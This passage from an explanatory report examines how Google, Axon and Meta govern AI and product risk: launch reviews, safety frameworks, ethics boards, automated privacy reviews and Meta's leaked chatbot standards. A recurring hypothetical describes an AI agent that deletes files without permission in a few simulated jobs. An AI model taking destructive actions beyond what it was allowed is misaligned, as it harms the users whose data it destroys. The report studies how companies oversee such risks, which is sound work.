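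Unlike Gebru, Chatterjee's team got a hearing on the technical merits from a group that looked at the experiments. The weakness of the review was that Dean, who ran Google's AI research, had co-written the *Nature* paper, so any committee member from that part of the company was assessing the work of their division's head. The members may have been scrupulous and entirely right, but their finding was unlikely to satisfy the losing side.

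Chatterjee sued in California, alleging that Google had fired him for objecting that it was overstating the results, including to a prospective cloud customer. In July 2023 a judge denied Google's request to dismiss the claim. At that stage a court assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal, so the ruling did not resolve the disputes over the chips or Google's motives. According to a court filing cited by Goldie and colleagues, Chatterjee told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. His statement bears on the accusation of fraud but not on the rebuttal, which was about whether the method outperformed its rivals.

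As an employer, Google could let its committee decide what employees published, but whether the method worked was a question for people who could run it. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tested it in 2023 and found that simulated annealing often did better. Goldie and colleagues objected that the group had skipped the step in which the software learns from earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* put an editor's note on the paper while it investigated. In 2024 it removed the note and published an addendum from the authors, leaving the paper in place.

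### Who approves a launch

Google's published rules on launches are clearer about the steps than about the people involved. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". This is the closest Google has come to describing a checkpoint that a new model must pass. Applications built on the models go through separate reviews, which combine a common launch system, central risk experts and forums for particular kinds of product. A year earlier, Google wrote that executives with expertise in responsible AI assess the test results and remaining risks "before making a launch decision".

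Google also has three councils that evaluate or advise on its AI work. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes it as an internal review group co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) write in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that Legg's council makes recommendations and that the Responsibility and Safety Council advises teams. The AGI Futures Council is made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, so its members are partly advising themselves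 when it makes recommendations to management and the board about long-term opportunities and risks.

Some of these councils have had the power to approve as well as advise, however. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published two months before Dragan and colleagues wrote, required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response plan when tests suggested that a Google model might be nearing a dangerous capability. The examples were the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google-wide Trust and Compliance Council, joined by "and/or", so approval from any one of them might have been enough.

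| Body | What it examines | Approves or advises |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | DeepMind's model releases | Approves |
| Product launch reviews | Applications built on the models | Executive reviewers decide, on Google's 2025 description |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Research, projects and collaborations | Advises; could approve response plans under the 2025 framework |
| AGI Safety Council | Extreme risks from AGI | Recommends; could approve response plans under the 2025 framework |
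| AGI Futures Council | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Recommends |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, sets out the steps for a model that might help someone carry out a major cyberattack:

1. Before the first outside release, evaluators run early-warning tests for the dangerous capability.
2. If the results cross an alert threshold, staff work out how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.
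3. Developers add safeguards and test them. Staff then assess the risk that remains. If the model has reached the critical level, they also write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.
4. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The model goes out only if the answer is yes.
5. After release, any material change to the safety case goes back to that function for review.

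The last step is a rule for reopening decisions, which is sensible because it requires new information, such as reports of incidents. Similarly, Google requires a new assessment of an updated model if it has gained meaningful capabilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. An employee can use either rule after finding that customers are getting around a safeguard, but not merely because they dislike the original decision.

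Google does not name the body that decides in step four. It may be the Launch Review forum, judging by Google's description of that forum two months earlier. In the short section on governance, Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not explain who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree. A member of the research organisation GovAI pointed out this gap in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but otherwise judged the new version an improvement.

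If the company with the file-deleting agent adopted these rules, its safety lead would know which tests to run and that someone must accept the remaining risk before Thursday's release, but not whom to persuade, whether a refusal was final or where to appeal.

The standard for acceptable risk also gives the unnamed body wide discretion. Reviewers may consider what rival models can do. Google reasons that if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, its own release adds little risk. That is often true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, and a reviewer who wants to refuse a release will be told that the danger already exists. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it writes that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them.

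In version 2.0, Google wrote that the response plan might put deployment or further development on hold if available safeguards were not enough. Google no longer mentions a hold in the matching passage of version 3.1. It still requires a review before release, so reviewers can keep a model off the market. For misuse risks, though, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external release, so developers can keep training the model and using it internally. By the time the governance function considers a release, the company may have spent months and a great deal of money on the model, and people who have already invested in a project find it hard to judge objectively, as with the divisions in Staw's experiment.

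### Moving the people who supply the evidence

A reviewer who can refuse a launch depends on the people who test the model. In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would soon move a team of about 90 testers from DeepMind to global affairs, its lobbying and public policy department. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation.

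Staff objected because they feared for the independence of their research and expected to see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report. Without that access, they said, they might not know the right questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. According to Shopifreaks' summary, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the staff had put their objections to managers.

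Google replied that many teams across the company work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The arrangement has some merit, because a tester who reports to the people building a model has an obvious reason to go easy on it. NASA avoids this problem by keeping its software checkers separate. Global affairs had also long housed the reviewers who applied Google's AI Principles.

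But Google had argued the opposite two years earlier. In April 2024, it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If being close to the developers helped then, the company should explain to its staff what has changed. Global affairs is also an odd place to look for independence. NASA's checkers report to people whose job is checking, whereas global affairs has lobbyists who must persuade governments that Google's models are safe, and a test result that suggests otherwise makes that harder.

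The timing made staff more suspicious. Earlier in August, Hassabis had given up the chief executive's title at DeepMind to become its chairman, and Dean had left Google. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that DeepMind's London staff were shocked and that some wondered whether Google was shifting power to its Californian headquarters. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees saw the changes as a further loss of the laboratory's independence, when Google's leaders wanted it to move faster.

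Whether the tests get worse depends on arrangements Google could still make, such as guaranteeing the team access to unreleased models and to the developers' training records, and letting it send its findings to the Launch Review forum without going through anyone in global affairs. If the team loses that access, the forum will still be able to refuse a model but will have less evidence for deciding when to do so.

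## Boards of outsiders at Google, Axon and Meta

In 2019, Google's global affairs department, which was due to receive the testers from DeepMind in 2026, tried another way of getting independent judgement. Its head, Kent Walker, announced a council of outsiders on 26 March, and Google closed it on 4 April. Outsiders are appealing after a dispute like the one over chip design because they don't depend on anyone involved for a promotion, but the company usually decides whether to take their advice.

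Axon and Meta kept their boards longer than Google did. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an advisory board in 2018, and most of the board's members left in 2022. Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020 and hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has promised to obey its rulings on those posts.

### Nine days at Google

Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members of Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, including a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss the hardest questions under Google's AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a summary. Piper's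 *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) also listed military work, which had prompted the Maven protests a year earlier, among the council's topics.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and member of the council, described the plan for its first meeting in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019). The members were to spend a full day looking for weaknesses in a face recognition policy Google had drafted. Bryson added that nobody meant the council to have executive control over Google.

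Before that meeting could happen, staff objected to the council's membership, mainly to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. An open letter quoted by Fortune (2019) called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". According to Boing Boing (2019), someone involved in the appointment had defended it as "diversity of thought", which the letter called a misuse of the language of diversity. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, the head of the drone company. The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for this work. Nearly 2,500 Google employees eventually signed the petition against James.

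Google blamed the controversy for the council's closure, saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" in "the current environment", as quoted in the BBC's *Google's ethics board shut down*. Several experts consulted for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* blamed the council's design. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a group needs the authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu, who ran an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought four meetings a year were too few to change the direction of research or products, and criticised Google for not explaining how it had selected the members.

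Bryson disagreed with much of the criticism. She thought Google had deliberately picked outspoken people who knew things its own staff did not, and that they would have tested the policy knowledgeably. She may be right, but this can't be checked because the council never met.

The petitioners had no formal say over the council, but they helped end it in nine days. The council had no power to stop a product. Walker's announcement included no procedure for challenging an appointment, so once the petition had gathered support, Google could only keep James, remove her under pressure or abandon the council. If Google had published its selection criteria and a list of candidates beforehand, the same argument would have happened while Google could still settle it.

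### What Axon's board could do

Axon set up its AI ethics board to advise on policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board then had 11 members, including lawyers, technologists and former police chiefs. Many civil rights advocates had declined Axon's invitation to join, partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements covered products still in development, but members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public.

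In return, Axon promised in writing to give the board a chance to discuss any new technology that carried substantial ethical risks, to explain how its algorithms worked and to describe the data behind them. Employees with concerns could take them to a board member who acted as an ombudsperson, outside their chain of command.

Axon's board learned that timing mattered a great deal. Axon's presentations took up much of the first meetings, and the board once heard about a product shortly before having to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance and scheduling meetings around its development schedule. The board wanted to see ideas before design work began, because changes are cheaper then and the company has less invested in the product.

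The best-known advice from Axon's board concerned face recognition. In June 2019 the board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and listed conditions for reconsidering. The software would need to be far more accurate and work equally well across races, ethnicities and genders. The board also wanted evidence of real benefits and an open democratic process in any place that adopted the technology.

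Axon agreed the same day. Complex quoted the chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". The board had asked for a broader commitment not to develop face matching products at all. Axon gave up fairly little by agreeing. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not have supported continuous scanning through an officer's shift anyway. The advice influenced a leading supplier of police cameras, but the episode doesn't show whether Axon would follow advice against something its chief executive badly wanted.

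### The vote on armed drones

That test came in 2022 over Axon's idea for a drone armed with a Taser, which the board studied for more than a year. Under the proposal being discussed, police would run a small pilot and use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 to recommend against even this limited pilot. Knowing that Axon could go ahead anyway, it also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

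A few weeks later, after mass shootings at a supermarket in Buffalo and a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan. Axon would place armed drones in schools and other public places in advance and surround them with cameras streaming live video. According to The Markup (2023), the board had never considered using the drone against mass shootings. It had warned Axon for years about constant real-time surveillance. Members who heard of the plan before the 2 June announcement pleaded with the company to hold back.

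Nine of the 13 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always understood their role to be advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They said they were resigning because Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and rushed ahead with surveillance and armed drones against their urging. The four members who had voted for the pilot could reasonably have shared that complaint, since Axon had not consulted them about drones in schools either.

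Smith had told the Associated Press the week before that he was pressing ahead, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. By the day of the resignations, Axon had paused the project. In a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), the company said the announcement was "intended to initiate a conversation".

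The threat of losing the board, together with wider public criticism, seems to have stopped the project within days, after the vote had failed to. But members can resign only once. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University that had organised the board's work, left at the same time. Axon therefore lost the people best placed to judge the drone if it revived the idea, and they could no longer see its plans early.

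### Axon after the resignations

Axon announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council that September, TMCnet (2022) reported. Its members include community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics in the US and Britain. In a version of *Our commitment to responsible innovation* archived in 2024, Axon said the council assesses only a limited number of early-stage products each year. The old board hadn't had time to examine every product either. When only some products are reviewed, a company that picks them itself can leave out the contentious ones. Axon had meanwhile bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported in 2023.

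Face recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began a month-long trial of Axon cameras that can recognise faces. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon* reported that the trial involved up to 50 officers and that no other force in the world had tested Axon's system. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch.

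Six years of improvements in the software are a fair reason to reopen the 2019 decision. The board had already set conditions to test the software against. Before any officer switched on a camera, Axon could have published its error rates for different groups and invited outsiders to compare them with those conditions. Smith attached no such conditions to his phrase "at this time", so Axon could decide for itself when that time had passed.

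Smith described the drone announcement as a conversation and the Edmonton trial as research. If a company has to consult only before a "launch", and its chief executive decides what counts as one, it can consult very late. A better rule would require consultation before specific events, such as the first public announcement or the first use outside the company's own premises.

### A case at Meta's Oversight Board

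Meta's board works more like an appeal court. Under its charter and bylaws, a case goes through these steps:

1. A user who objects to Meta's decision on a post appeals to Meta first and then to the board. Meta can also refer cases itself.
2. A committee of board members selects a small number of cases, favouring difficult ones that could affect many other users.
3. A panel of five members reads statements from the user and Meta, invites public comments and puts questions to the company.
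4. The panel sends its draft to the whole board, and a majority can ask a new panel to look again.
5. The board publishes its decision, usually within about 90 days. Meta then has seven days to carry it out, unless doing so would break the law, and must treat identical posts in the same context alike where it can.
6. Meta replies publicly to any wider recommendations, normally within 60 days, but does not have to follow them.

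In September 2026, for instance, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave a deepfake of a local politician in Scotland on Facebook. A deepfake is a video altered or generated by AI, and the board found that this one contained hate speech against refugees (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, the board also ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations. Meta had to take down both videos, but it could refuse to change the rules that had let them stay up.

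In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

Even a binding ruling can leave the difficult decision to the company. When Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, it referred the case to the board. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not include indefinite penalties, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Although the board could overrule Facebook, it had trouble getting evidence from the company, which had declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions.

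### The trust and the figures

Meta pays for the board through a trust, a separate legal entity whose trustees control the money. The company put in $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Meta can amend the charter only with the agreement of the trustees and a majority of the board. These protections are much better than those Google's council or Axon's board had. But the board will need more money at some point, and Meta is the obvious source.

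Stephen Neal, who chairs the trust, wrote in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* that the board's co-chairs had since joined the managers of the company that runs it, while the board stayed independent of Meta and its financial support. This gives people who decide cases more control over the board's budget, but they also have to think about how to manage money that ultimately comes from Meta.

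In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta's original ruling in around 90% of those decisions. The board looks for doubtful cases, so this rate can't be applied to Meta's decisions in general. In many of these cases, Meta admitted its mistake as soon as the board asked about the post. Meta's own appeals process had therefore missed errors that the company could recognise when asked to look again.

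As of its 2024 annual report, the Oversight Board had made 317 recommendations since 2021. It counted 74% of them as implemented, in progress or work that Meta said it already did. The last group should be counted separately, since recommending something a company already does changes nothing. Meta's Louise Turner (2026) wrote in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta was tracking 326 recommendations it had responded to by December 2025. Some recommendations had large effects. After one set, Meta began labelling content that AI had created or altered, which affects far more posts than the board could ever rule on.

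### What the board could not stop in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers in the US and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. It also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, including what people may post about immigrants and gay and transgender people, and stopped using automated systems to search for less serious violations. Together these changes probably affected more posts in a day than the board had ruled on since it began.

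The board had no power to block any of this, because it hears appeals about posts, not about changes of policy. Meta can ask for its advice before adopting a policy, but doesn't have to. The board at first welcomed the plan to rethink fact-checking. In April, in its first rulings to take account of the new rules, it criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its usual procedure, and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights. It also ordered Meta to take down three posts that had supported riots in Britain the previous summer. Meta had to comply with that order, but the new rules stayed in place.

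A board that applies a company's rules depends on the company not to weaken them. Meta's Oversight Board also weighs the company's decisions against international human rights standards, not only Meta's own rules, but it can bind Meta only one case at a time. Google's reviewers had a similar problem a month later, when executives deleted the company's list of prohibited applications.

Meta still readily praises the board where the two agree. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), which covers the months of the policy change, highlighted the board's help in reducing "over-enforcement", the removal of posts that broke no rule. The board has been less satisfied and, Dawn reported, admitted to frustrations in a review of its first five years.

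The Oversight Board can also be too slow to act before an election. In October 2026, two weeks before the US midterms, its co-chairs issued a public statement criticizing Meta's handling of an Instagram account for the "No Kings" protests against Trump and of elections in Brazil. Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). A decision that takes 90 days would have come after the vote. The board can hurry urgent cases, but here its co-chairs made a public complaint, which any advisory body could have done.

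### Binding orders or broad advice

Schuett and colleagues group the choices in designing an AI ethics board under five headings, and the table compares the three boards under each. The pay figures come from the Axon board's first report and, for Google's council, from Futurism.

| Design choice | Google's council | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise on hard questions under the AI Principles | Advise on policing technology, ideally before design begins | Decide appeals over posts and recommend policy |
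| Legal structure | Panel created by Google | Panel created by Axon | Separate company funded by a trust |
| Who picks members | Google | Axon at first, then existing members had a say | Meta picked the first co-chairs, who helped pick the rest |
| Are decisions binding? | No | No | On posts, but not on policy |
| Resources | Unpaid, four meetings planned | $5,000 a year per member and $5,000 per full meeting | Paid members and staff, with $280 million promised by 2022 |

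Anyone can check whether a company complied with a binding mandate, for example by seeing whether the video is gone after seven days. A company can more easily follow advice only in part. When Axon's board asked it not to develop a product, Axon agreed only not to sell one for the time being. A binding mandate also works when the company disagrees, which is when people most need it.

Companies give outsiders binding power over decisions where an unfavorable ruling does the company little harm. Meta could accept its Oversight Board's rulings because no single post matters much to its revenue. An AI company would find it far harder to let outsiders veto a model that had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, and the outsiders might not want to make that decision based on four meetings a year. Outsiders can advise on these larger questions because the company keeps control. Axon's board had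 no power to give orders, but it influenced every body camera the company sold for six years.

The choice therefore depends on the kind of decision. Some decisions at AI companies resemble Meta's cases in that they are numerous and separate, and the company can lose one without serious harm. An example is whether to let researchers publish a paper. An outside panel with the power to decide Timnit Gebru's appeal could have read the confidential objections and ruled on whether they justified withdrawing the paper. Google would have risked an awkward conference paper. It could still have tightened its publication rules afterwards, but only openly and for everyone.

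For releases, advice with firm duties attached seems more realistic. Piper suggested, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), that a better Google board would publish specific recommendations and that Google would explain whether it had followed them and why. Meta already has to do roughly this. Axon's experience suggests adding a short delaying veto, so that the company can't announce a risky product until the board has had a fixed time to examine it. Two weeks would have given Axon's board members a chance to consider drones in schools, and Smith time to reconsider after Uvalde. The company could still have overruled the board, but only after hearing its views on the plan actually being announced.

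In the invented company, an advisory board with this power would see the results of the 200 simulated jobs before Thursday's release and could ask what caused the four deletions. A board like Meta's would hear from the hospital after the agent had deleted its files. It could perhaps order compensation, but it could not rule on whether the company should have released the agent. Meta's board cannot rule on the release of Meta's own products either, and the company relies on internal reviews to decide whether they are safe to launch.

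## Meta: product risk reviews and their automation

Meta is legally required to conduct privacy reviews. In 2019 the US government accused the company, then called Facebook, of violating a 2012 order on users' privacy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, had referred the case. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) followed in April and runs for at least 20 years.

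### What the FTC order requires

Meta must carry out a privacy review before it introduces or changes any product, service or practice that uses people's personal information. The review has to assess the risks, the safeguards and whether users get enough notice. Meta then records the outcome, such as approval, approval on condition that the team adds safeguards, or rejection. Launching without this review breaks the order even if nobody is harmed.

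Meta also has to write a report on any change that carries a material risk, including anything aimed at children or involving health, financial or biometric data. The report must list the safeguards Meta knew about but didn't adopt, with a reason for each, so it should include any safeguard that a reviewer argued for unsuccessfully.

Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers send a summary of these reports to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to an outside assessor. Zuckerberg and the officers then certify to the FTC that the privacy programme complies with the order. The FTC (2019) warned that a false certification would expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties. But Zuckerberg is allowed to rely on the summaries, incident reports and certifications from staff, so he can sign without reading any of the reviews himself.

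The assessor examines the whole programme every two years and can't base its findings mainly on what Meta's managers assert. It also meets a committee of independent directors every quarter, partly without management present. Meta chooses the assessor, but the committee and the regulator must approve the choice. Meta can't remove the assessor or the compliance officers unless a majority of the committee agrees.

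The assessor judges the programme but doesn't approve launches. The first assessor, a consultancy called Protiviti, reported in 2021 that the foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work" remained. In its 2023 *Order to Show Cause*, the FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. This would have given the assessor a delaying veto over every launch, so that even a weakness in staff training could have held up an unrelated change to WhatsApp. By January 2025 the FTC had issued a decision on its authority to modify the order, according to the case timeline in its *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

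The 2020 order covers only the handling of personal information, so it doesn't require Meta to review whether a feature spreads falsehoods. It also doesn't require a person to do the reviews, and it directs Meta to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods".

### From expert review to an instant decision

Before automation, a group of privacy experts from several departments evaluated each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they and the product team disagreed, the dispute went to product and policy leaders and ultimately to Zuckerberg, according to a version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* that describes 2023. A technical review then checked that engineers had built the agreed safeguards.

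That last check matters because a well-designed product can still fail if its code is faulty. Facebook told parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. According to the FTC, coding errors in 2018 and 2019 let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

The 2023 process handled about 1,200 products, features and data practices a month. The figure rose to 1,400 in a later version of Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* and to 1,800 in the version describing 2025, or roughly 85 every working day. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start.

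Meta began by weakening the reviewers. In February 2025 The Fly, summarising a report by The Information, wrote that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches and that Meta would review their earlier decisions because some practices had become "risk-averse". Excessive caution by reviewers is a weaker reason to reopen settled decisions than new evidence about the risks.

The larger change came to light that May. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for NPR on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Suppose an Instagram team wants to show users which of their friends are nearby. Under the new process, this invented feature would go through the following steps:

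1. The team fills in a questionnaire. It answers that the feature uses location data and that teenagers can switch it on.
2. Software identifies the areas of risk, here location and young users, and in most cases returns an "instant decision" with a list of requirements.
3. The team builds what the list requires, such as a way to delete a user's location history within a fixed time on request.
4. The team verifies that it has met the requirements and launches the feature.

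Under the old system, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Now the team that wants to launch it supplies the evidence, confirms its own compliance and decides whether a person should review the project. A person does so if the team decides that the project involves new risks or wants more feedback.

Meta was also considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people and "integrity", a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would remain with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement.

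### What staff feared and how Meta replied

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. It does evaluate them on how fast they launch products. Krieger had seen some earlier self-assessments become box-checking that missed significant risks. A former executive expected faster launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" to cause more harm. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems that the company should have taken more seriously.

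Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that staff had looked for parts of their decisions that they could write down in advance and have a system apply, "rather than having people remember to do things". He gave the example of data deletion rules written by people, which software could apply to a new product before a final human review.

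This is a reasonable defence for routine cases. A rule about deleting data applies in the same way to the eightieth project of the day as to the first. But the answers on the questionnaire determine which rules apply. In the invented company with the file-deleting agent, the product lead believes that a faulty test caused the four deletions. If a form asked whether the agent deletes files without permission, the product lead could honestly answer no, and that answer wouldn't trigger a review by a person. The safety lead, who disagrees, might never see the form.

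Random audits are a good way to measure how often the software is wrong, but they stop few individual mistakes. Suppose software decides 90% of 1,800 monthly cases (1,620) and wrongly clears one in 200, an error rate invented for this example. About eight flawed projects would then get through each month. Auditors who re-examined a random 5% of the automated cases would find about one every two and a half months, perhaps after its launch. Meta could catch more by auditing some categories heavily, such as features for teenagers.

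Human reviewers also make mistakes, so it is useful to compare the software's error rate with theirs. Protti wrote in March 2026 that "the results are clear" but gave no figures for missed risks or for how often experts overrule the software.

By then Meta had fewer people who could overrule decisions. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, mostly those of people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites the New York Times. Protti told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results.

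Protti's 2026 post describes a system in which AI does the first pass in most cases and scans code as engineers write it. Protti calls manual processes "the fallback — not the default". Protti says experts double-check for accuracy but does not specify whether they check every result or only a sample.

According to the 2025 version of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, senior experts make critical decisions about products that existing requirements don't cover, such as certain AI features, and Meta then turns those decisions into requirements for later projects. The section on risk review no longer mentions escalation to the chief executive. Meta may have kept that rule, but it has little effect on a project that only software has reviewed, because escalation requires a reviewer who disagrees with the product team.

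Under the 2020 order, the regulator can still ask for the quarterly reports, interview employees who agree to talk and read the assessor's working documents. The assessor must also judge whether the reviews are effective, however Meta conducts them.

### The chatbot standards

Human reviewers can also approve the wrong thing. On 14 August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in a story that Global News also ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

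The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They also allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role-play with children. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised. The company declined to comment on the passage about race or to provide the updated document.

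Reviewers could probably have noticed the problem with the passages about children. The document gave worked examples and set a limit on what a chatbot could say about children under 13, so somebody had thought about what to allow. Three departments then approved the document, which, according to Stone, contradicted the company's own policies.

Reuters didn't report what each department had checked. The lawyers may have looked only for legal risk and the engineers only for rules they could implement, each assuming that someone else had considered whether the rules were ethical. Approvals from several departments give little protection if none of them examines the part that is wrong, and the document's length probably made such an oversight more likely.

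The approvers may also have known what Zuckerberg, their chief executive, wanted. According to a Reuters report quoted by Common Dreams and based on two people's accounts, he scolded managers in 2024 for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. The report doesn't link his complaints to the approval of the standards, but a reviewer who wanted stricter rules would have had to escalate the dispute towards Zuckerberg, who was asking for looser ones.

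Pressure from outside Meta led to restrictions that its internal process had not produced. Senator Ed Markey, who had warned Meta about chatbots and minors in 2023, wrote again to urge the company to keep minors off them altogether. The Decoder reported that Meta later set its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm.

### Skipped reviews, rushed reviews and bad standards

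A company can detect skipped reviews by comparing its list of launches with its list of reviews. Software makes reviews harder to skip, because engineers can build this check into their release tools. Meta's automation may well have reduced the number of skipped reviews.

A rushed review is harder to find because its paperwork is complete and marked "approved". The mistake is discovered only if someone repeats the review more carefully or users get hurt. Reviewers need enough time and staff, and the power to delay a launch until they finish. In 2025 Meta reduced its review staff and their power to delay launches.

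More time and more staff don't correct a bad standard, so someone has to test the standard itself. A careful second reviewer who applied the chatbot standards would have approved the same conversations with children, and an auditor checking for compliance would have found no fault with either reviewer. Meta could have shown the worked examples to child-protection specialists who had not helped write them and asked which ones they would refuse. It could also have let any employee who found an indefensible example reopen the standard, without waiting for a journalist to raise the problem.

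EPIC, an American privacy group, argued that AI can't overcome Meta's flawed policies. An automated system that turns past decisions into requirements will repeat a bad decision in every similar case. But once somebody notices the problem, Meta can correct it in all future cases by changing one rule.

The invented company's agent deleted files without permission in four of 200 simulated jobs, or 2%. If the company's standard allowed unauthorised deletions in up to 3% of jobs, honest and unhurried reviewers would approve it for use in hospitals.

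## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2021 to 2023: a skipped review and a reversed dismissal

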